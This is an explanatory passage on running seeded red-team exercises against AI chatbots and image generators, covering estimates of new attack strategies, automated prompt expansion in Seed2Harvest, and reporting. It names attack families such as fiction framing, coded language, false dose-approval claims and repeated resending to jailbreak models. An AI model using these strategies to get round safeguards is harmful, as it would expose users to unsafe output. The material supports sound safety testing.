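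If all experts start without seeds and get them later, each expert's results can be compared before and after. But experts improve with practice, and the developer may change the model in the meantime. To account for this, a random half of the experts can get seeds while the others continue without them. Suppose both halves succeed 45% of the time at first, and later the experts with seeds reach 60% and the others 52%. The experts with seeds improved by 15 percentage points, but the others improved by seven through practice or other changes that affected everyone, so the best estimate of the seeds' effect is eight points.

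Giving experts different seeds protects the variety of the team's work, though each expert may still copy their own seed. It helps to give each seed to two experts, because if only one expert receives a seed and does well, the organiser can't tell whether the seed or the expert was responsible. Twelve experts with two seeds each would then need 12 different seeds, rather than the two needed if everyone received the same ones.

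A cap of, say, five successful attacks per strategy discourages experts from collecting easy successes, but it can also stop an expert who is about to find something worse. Exempting attacks that raise the severity would let the pharmacist continue with the false approval as long as the consequences for the patient kept getting more serious. A cap suits an exercise meant to find failures, but not a trial of whether seeds narrow the search, because it would suppress the repetition that the trial is supposed to measure.

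### Exploiting known weaknesses and exploring for new ones

Seeded work mainly exploits known weaknesses, while unseeded work mainly searches for new ones. How to divide experts' hours between them depends partly on how much experts could still find through each, which the organiser can estimate from the results so far.

The *Good–Turing estimate* comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. If a group has n successes, and f₁ strategies appear in exactly one of them, then

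chance that the next success shows a new strategy ≈ f₁ / n

You can see why by removing each success from the set in turn and checking whether any of the others uses the same strategy. If none does, the strategy would have been new, and this happens for exactly f₁ of the n successes.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's experts have produced these results (the figures are invented):

| | Seeded work | Unseeded work |
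|---|---|---|
| Successes | 40 | 25 |
| Strategies seen once | 4 | 10 |
| Chance that the next success shows a new strategy | 4/40 = 0.1 | 10/25 = 0.4 |
| Successes per hour | 2 | 1 |
| New strategies per hour | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Seeded experts succeed twice as often, but unseeded experts find new strategies at twice the rate. The next hour of expert time should go to unseeded work unless a new strategy from seeded work is more than twice as valuable as one from unseeded work, for example because it usually leads to more serious harm. This comparison counts only new strategies, so if the organiser mainly wants to know how bad a known failure can get, the number of severe findings per hour is a better guide.

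The organiser should recalculate the rate of new strategies after every block of work, because they become harder to find as more are found. Suppose ten more unseeded hours bring ten successes. Three use new strategies, four repeat strategies that had appeared only once, and three repeat common ones. Nine strategies now appear once among 35 successes, so the estimated rate is about 0.26 new strategies an hour. If another ten hours bring ten successes, including two new strategies and four repeats of strategies seen only once, the rate falls to 7/45, or about 0.16, and seeded work becomes the better choice.

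Software testers have applied the same estimate to fuzzing. *STADS* (2018) describes a week-long run on a program that reads JPEG images. Each "strategy" was a path through the program's code. After 12 hours, 447 paths had come up exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, which implied a new path about every 1.5 minutes. After 24 hours, 95 paths had come up exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, which implied a new path about every 15 minutes.

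The fuzzer's own display showed the time since the last new path, which was about 18 minutes at the first reading, when the search was productive, and 31 seconds at the second, when new paths were becoming rare. Anyone relying on that figure would have misjudged the search both times. An organiser who keeps a group going because somebody found something new this morning could make the same mistake.

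### Small numbers and overlapping findings

With a few dozen successes, the estimate is rough. If the number of strategies seen once varies by about its square root, as random counts often do, the two rates in the example are 0.2 ± 0.1 and 0.4 ± 0.13. The standard error of the difference is about 0.16, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) studies how to divide a budget of tries among several sources to find as many different items as possible. Its "experts" are random sources of items, and the original problem was to find dangerous faults in a power grid. The paper gives an error margin for the Good–Turing estimate that holds however common or rare the items are. With 40 successes and 95% confidence, the margin is about ±0.8, which is too wide to be useful for a number between 0 and 1. Narrowing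 it to ±0.1 would take about 2,550 successes. Real errors are usually much smaller than this worst-case margin, but still too large to justify reporting a red team's estimate to two decimal places.

Bubeck and colleagues also warn that always choosing the source with the highest estimate is risky. If the first four unseeded successes used two strategies twice each, no strategy would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate for unseeded work would be zero. The organiser would then stop the unseeded work and never discover that the estimate was wrong. Their method, Good-UCB, prevents a source from being abandoned too early by adding a bonus to each estimate, with larger bonuses for sources that have fewer results. An organiser can get much of the same protection by reserving a minimum share of hours, such as a fifth, for unseeded work.

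A strategy should count as seen once only if it appears once across the seeded and unseeded work combined. Suppose three of the ten strategies in the unseeded column also appear in the seeded results, and one of those three is also among the four in the seeded column. The unseeded rate then falls to 7/25, or 0.28 an hour, and the seeded rate falls to (3/40) × 2, or 0.15 an hour. Strategies already in the stock of seeds should not count as new either, and excluding them will usually lower the seeded rate further.

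Errors in dividing the time tend to correct themselves, because a neglected source still holds the findings it could have revealed. Bubeck and colleagues call this a "restoring property". They also compare a fixed equal split with the best division in a simplified case, where the sources don't overlap and hold equal numbers of equally likely items. Suppose the chances of a new finding start at 0.1 and 0.4, and the organiser wants both below 0.05. The best division takes a number of tries proportional to ln(0.1/0.05) + ln(0.4/0.05) = 2.8. The corresponding figure for an equal split is 2 × ln(0.4/0.05) = 4.2, so it takes 50% more tries.

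A mistake in dividing expert time can't always be corrected. The release date may end the search first, and an expert who has seen a seed can't go back to unseeded work. When the rates for seeded and unseeded work are close, it makes sense to hold the seeds back a little longer, because the organiser can still hand them out later.

Moving hours between seeded and unseeded work in response to results can also spoil the comparison between the groups, for example if most of the later hours are seeded and the model has changed by then. One solution is to fix the schedule for the first part of the exercise and adapt the rest. For example, twelve experts with ten hours each could all spend four hours without seeds. For the next three hours, six chosen at random would get seeds and the other six would continue without them. The comparison would then be complete, and the organiser could use its result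 to decide whether to give the other six seeds for the last three hours.

### How adaptive testers break the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that each success is an independent draw from a fixed set of possibilities, that success rates stay constant, and that the strategy labels are correct. Experts violate the first two assumptions whenever they learn from their recent attempts.

As experts learn, the estimate can become too low or too high. If an expert finds a new strategy and immediately uses it five more times, the estimate falls because that strategy has now been seen six times instead of once. The expert may still have plenty of other ideas. Another expert might deliberately avoid repeats. After 25 successes with 25 strategies, the estimated chance that the next success shows a new strategy would be 100%, even if the expert had just run out of ideas. A cap of one attack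 per strategy would have the same effect on everybody's results, so the organiser can't combine a tight cap with this estimate.

Fuzzers that learn from feedback have a similar problem, because their chance of finding a particular error rises as the run goes on. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias and propose new estimators to deal with it. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues write that this bias prevents accurate estimates of how much code a fuzzer could reach.

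The figures in *STADS* suggest how large such errors can be. The paper estimates the total number of paths by adding f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. This gives about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was apparently too high and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low, though each was based on tens of millions of inputs. An organiser with only 40 successes therefore should not claim that the experts have found 90% of the strategies that exist.

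A conversation can also combine several strategies, so the expected number of new strategies per success can be higher than the chance that a success reveals any new strategy. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains the same effect in software testing. If the ten strategies seen once in the unseeded work came from only six conversations, the next success would bring 0.4 new strategies on average, but the chance of at least one would be 6/25, or 24%.

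The organiser can check the estimate against what the experts find next. If it predicts four new strategies in ten hours and the experts find none, something has changed in how they work or in the model. Even an accurate estimate applies only to what these experts can find with these methods. If the rate for seeded pharmacists is close to zero, they will find little in more hours of the same work, but a children's nurse might still notice failures they missed.

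### From expert findings back to automated methods

After the experts finish, automated methods can produce variations on their findings, and the variations that succeed can become seeds for the next round of experts.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes part of this cycle, in which the company turns data from red-teaming campaigns into automated tests that it can repeat on later models. Ahmad and colleagues explain how this worked for the image generator DALL-E 3. Human testers found gaps in its protection against misleading images, sexual content and images of self-harm, and OpenAI then used GPT-4 to write more prompts like the testers'. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites each request before the image generator receives it, so OpenAI had a GPT-4 classifier check whether that model refused or safely rewrote the prompts.

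Findings from GPT-4's testers led to new research as well as new prompts. The testers noticed that the model could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then studied whether one model could encode a message that another could read.

These older accounts come from a time when OpenAI itself wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new but ineffective attacks. They show that moving from human red teaming to automated testing was practical, but they don't report how varied the expanded tests were or whether experts later received the results as seeds.

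### What Seed2Harvest measured

Seed2Harvest, a method from Google DeepMind, Harvard and the University of Zurich, provides figures for the same step. It attacks image generators, starting from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest's collection of prompts that look harmless but lead to unsafe images. One example is "Friday Prayers", which produced pictures of only Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services.

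Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, removed duplicates from 6,105 contest prompts, which left 3,748, and chose 250 seeds for each of four kinds of failure: bias, hate, sexual content and violence. From the contestants' notes, they identified seven strategies, such as coded language, double meanings, and changes of place or social group. Four language models each wrote five variations of every seed for every strategy. For each seed and strategy, software sorted the 20 candidates into four groups by embedding and kept one from each. This would have produced 28 new prompts per seed, or 28,000 in total, but the models refused some requests and the final number was 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, while collecting the original prompts had taken months.

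Five image generators turned the prompts into more than 138,000 images. Three classifiers then judged how many were unsafe.

| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human seeds | 41% | 15% | 18% |
| Expanded from seeds without strategies | 40% | 3% | 17% |
| Written from strategies without seeds | 51% | 2% | 12% |
| Expanded from seeds with strategies | 31% | 36% | 12% |

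The team describes the success rates of the human and expanded prompts as comparable. The averages over the three classifiers are, at about 25% for the human seeds and 26% for the expanded prompts. But with the expanded prompts, the rate fell by a quarter or more on two classifiers and more than doubled on the third. The comparison also favours the human seeds, because their figures come from images that contestants chose to submit, whereas each generator made one new image for each expanded prompt.

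The classifiers are poorly suited to detecting some of the failures. NudeNet detects nudity, and the concepts listed for the Stable Diffusion filter are all sexual. Yet that filter flagged 41% of the images from the bias prompts, a slightly higher share than for the sexual prompts. Either many of the expanded bias prompts produced sexual images, or the filter was often wrong. In either case, the flags don't show that those prompts still revealed stereotypes.

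The number of different places named in the prompts rose from 58 to 535, and the entropy of the place names rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, equivalent to going from about 39 equally common places to about 179. But the expanded set was nearly 28 times larger, and one of the seven strategies was to change the place, so the team had asked for much of this increase. The set that used seeds without strategies named 186 places in only about 1,000 prompts.

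In *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) report similar results on three datasets, with about 20 times the coverage of places and social groups on average. They again describe the attacks as about as effective as the human ones. *Lexically-constrained automated prompt augmentation*, an earlier study with the same contest data, used only two strategies, and its prompts had about 72% of the human prompts' failure rate for inappropriate content.

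Seed2Harvest is good evidence that software can apply human strategies in many new settings. It doesn't show that software can find new ones, because every prompt had to follow one of seven strategies that people had already used. Quaye and colleagues warn that if the seeds lack variety, the expansion may repeat or amplify their biases. The studies also end once the software has expanded the prompts, so they don't show what experts would do with the expanded set.

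### How a loop can recycle one family of attacks

A second or third round can make the seeds less varied even if nobody intends it. Suppose 40% of the seeds present the request as fiction, and these seeds produce twice as many successes per seed as the others. If the successes become the seeds for the next round, the ratio of fiction seeds to other seeds doubles each round.

Fresh unseeded work limits the effect. In the last column of the table, 30% of each new stock comes from experts who have seen no seeds, and 40% of their successes use fiction. (All the figures are invented.)

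| Stock | Share of fiction, seeded work only | Share of fiction, 30% of the stock from unseeded work |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 40% |
| After round 1 | 57% | 52% |
| After round 2 | 73% | 60% |
| After round 3 | 84% | 64% |
| After round 4 | 91% | 67% |

With seeded work alone, fiction eventually makes up the whole stock. Adding unseeded work holds its share at about 69%, which is still large, so the organiser should also limit how many seeds may come from one family. This limit doesn't replace unseeded work, because it can only rebalance the strategies already in the stock and unseeded experts can add new ones.

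Keeping this up takes planning, because each round needs experts who have not seen earlier seeds. If an organiser has 20 suitable physicians and shows seeds to a different five each round, nobody is left for unseeded work after the fourth. The organiser could recruit new people for each round, or set aside a few who never receive seeds. Those few would gradually run out of their own ideas, so some new recruits are worth having anyway.

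### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a seeded exercise only if they know how the organiser ran it. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose which versions of a model they tested and when, the areas of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. A report on a seeded exercise should add at least the following:

| Item | What the pharmacy chain might write | What readers can check |
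|---|---|---|
| Sources of the seeds | Four from generalists, two from the scanner | Whether the seeds came from a narrow range of attackers |
| Selection rule | Success in at least three of five reruns, then equal weight for severity and difference | Whether the organiser simply picked the strongest attacks |
| Who saw which seeds | Six of 12 pharmacists saw two seeds each, after their fourth hour | Whether the unseeded work was clean |
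| Hours in each arm | 84 unseeded, 36 seeded, and the scoring time for each | Whether more findings came only from more time |
| Results in each arm | Attempts, successes, severe findings, and strategies with the number seen once | Whether seeds improved success at the cost of variety |

The report should also say how many tries counted as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model with no jailbreak. They sent each request 50 times, at a setting that made the replies vary widely, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 tries. Different judges scored the two results, but they suggest that much of the method's apparent effectiveness came from repeated tries. If seeded experts resend their attacks more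 often than unseeded experts do, seeding could likewise look more effective than it is.

The judge's errors need separate figures for each arm as well. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = α × (share of real successes accepted) + (1 − α) × (share of failures wrongly accepted)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both fail 50% of the time. The judge scores 80% of each model's replies correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's mistakes could also differ between seeded and unseeded attacks. For example, many seeds might ask for stories, and replies in that form might easily fool the judge.

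### Success with seeds and failure in ordinary use

A seeded success rate depends on the seeds as well as the chatbot. The organiser chose seeds that had already worked on this model, then asked skilled people to build on them. Stronger seeds would raise the rate even if the chatbot stayed the same, so a rate of 60% doesn't show what share of conversations the chatbot fails in.

How often a model fails in ordinary use depends on what people ask it. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has a million conversations a month. In ten of them, a customer falsely claims that somebody has approved a higher dose, and the chatbot gives in 60% of the time, resulting in six failures. In another 2,000, a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, and the chatbot gets the dose wrong 5% of the time, resulting in 100 failures despite the far lower failure rate. To estimate such numbers, the chain would need pharmacists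 to score a random sample of real conversations.
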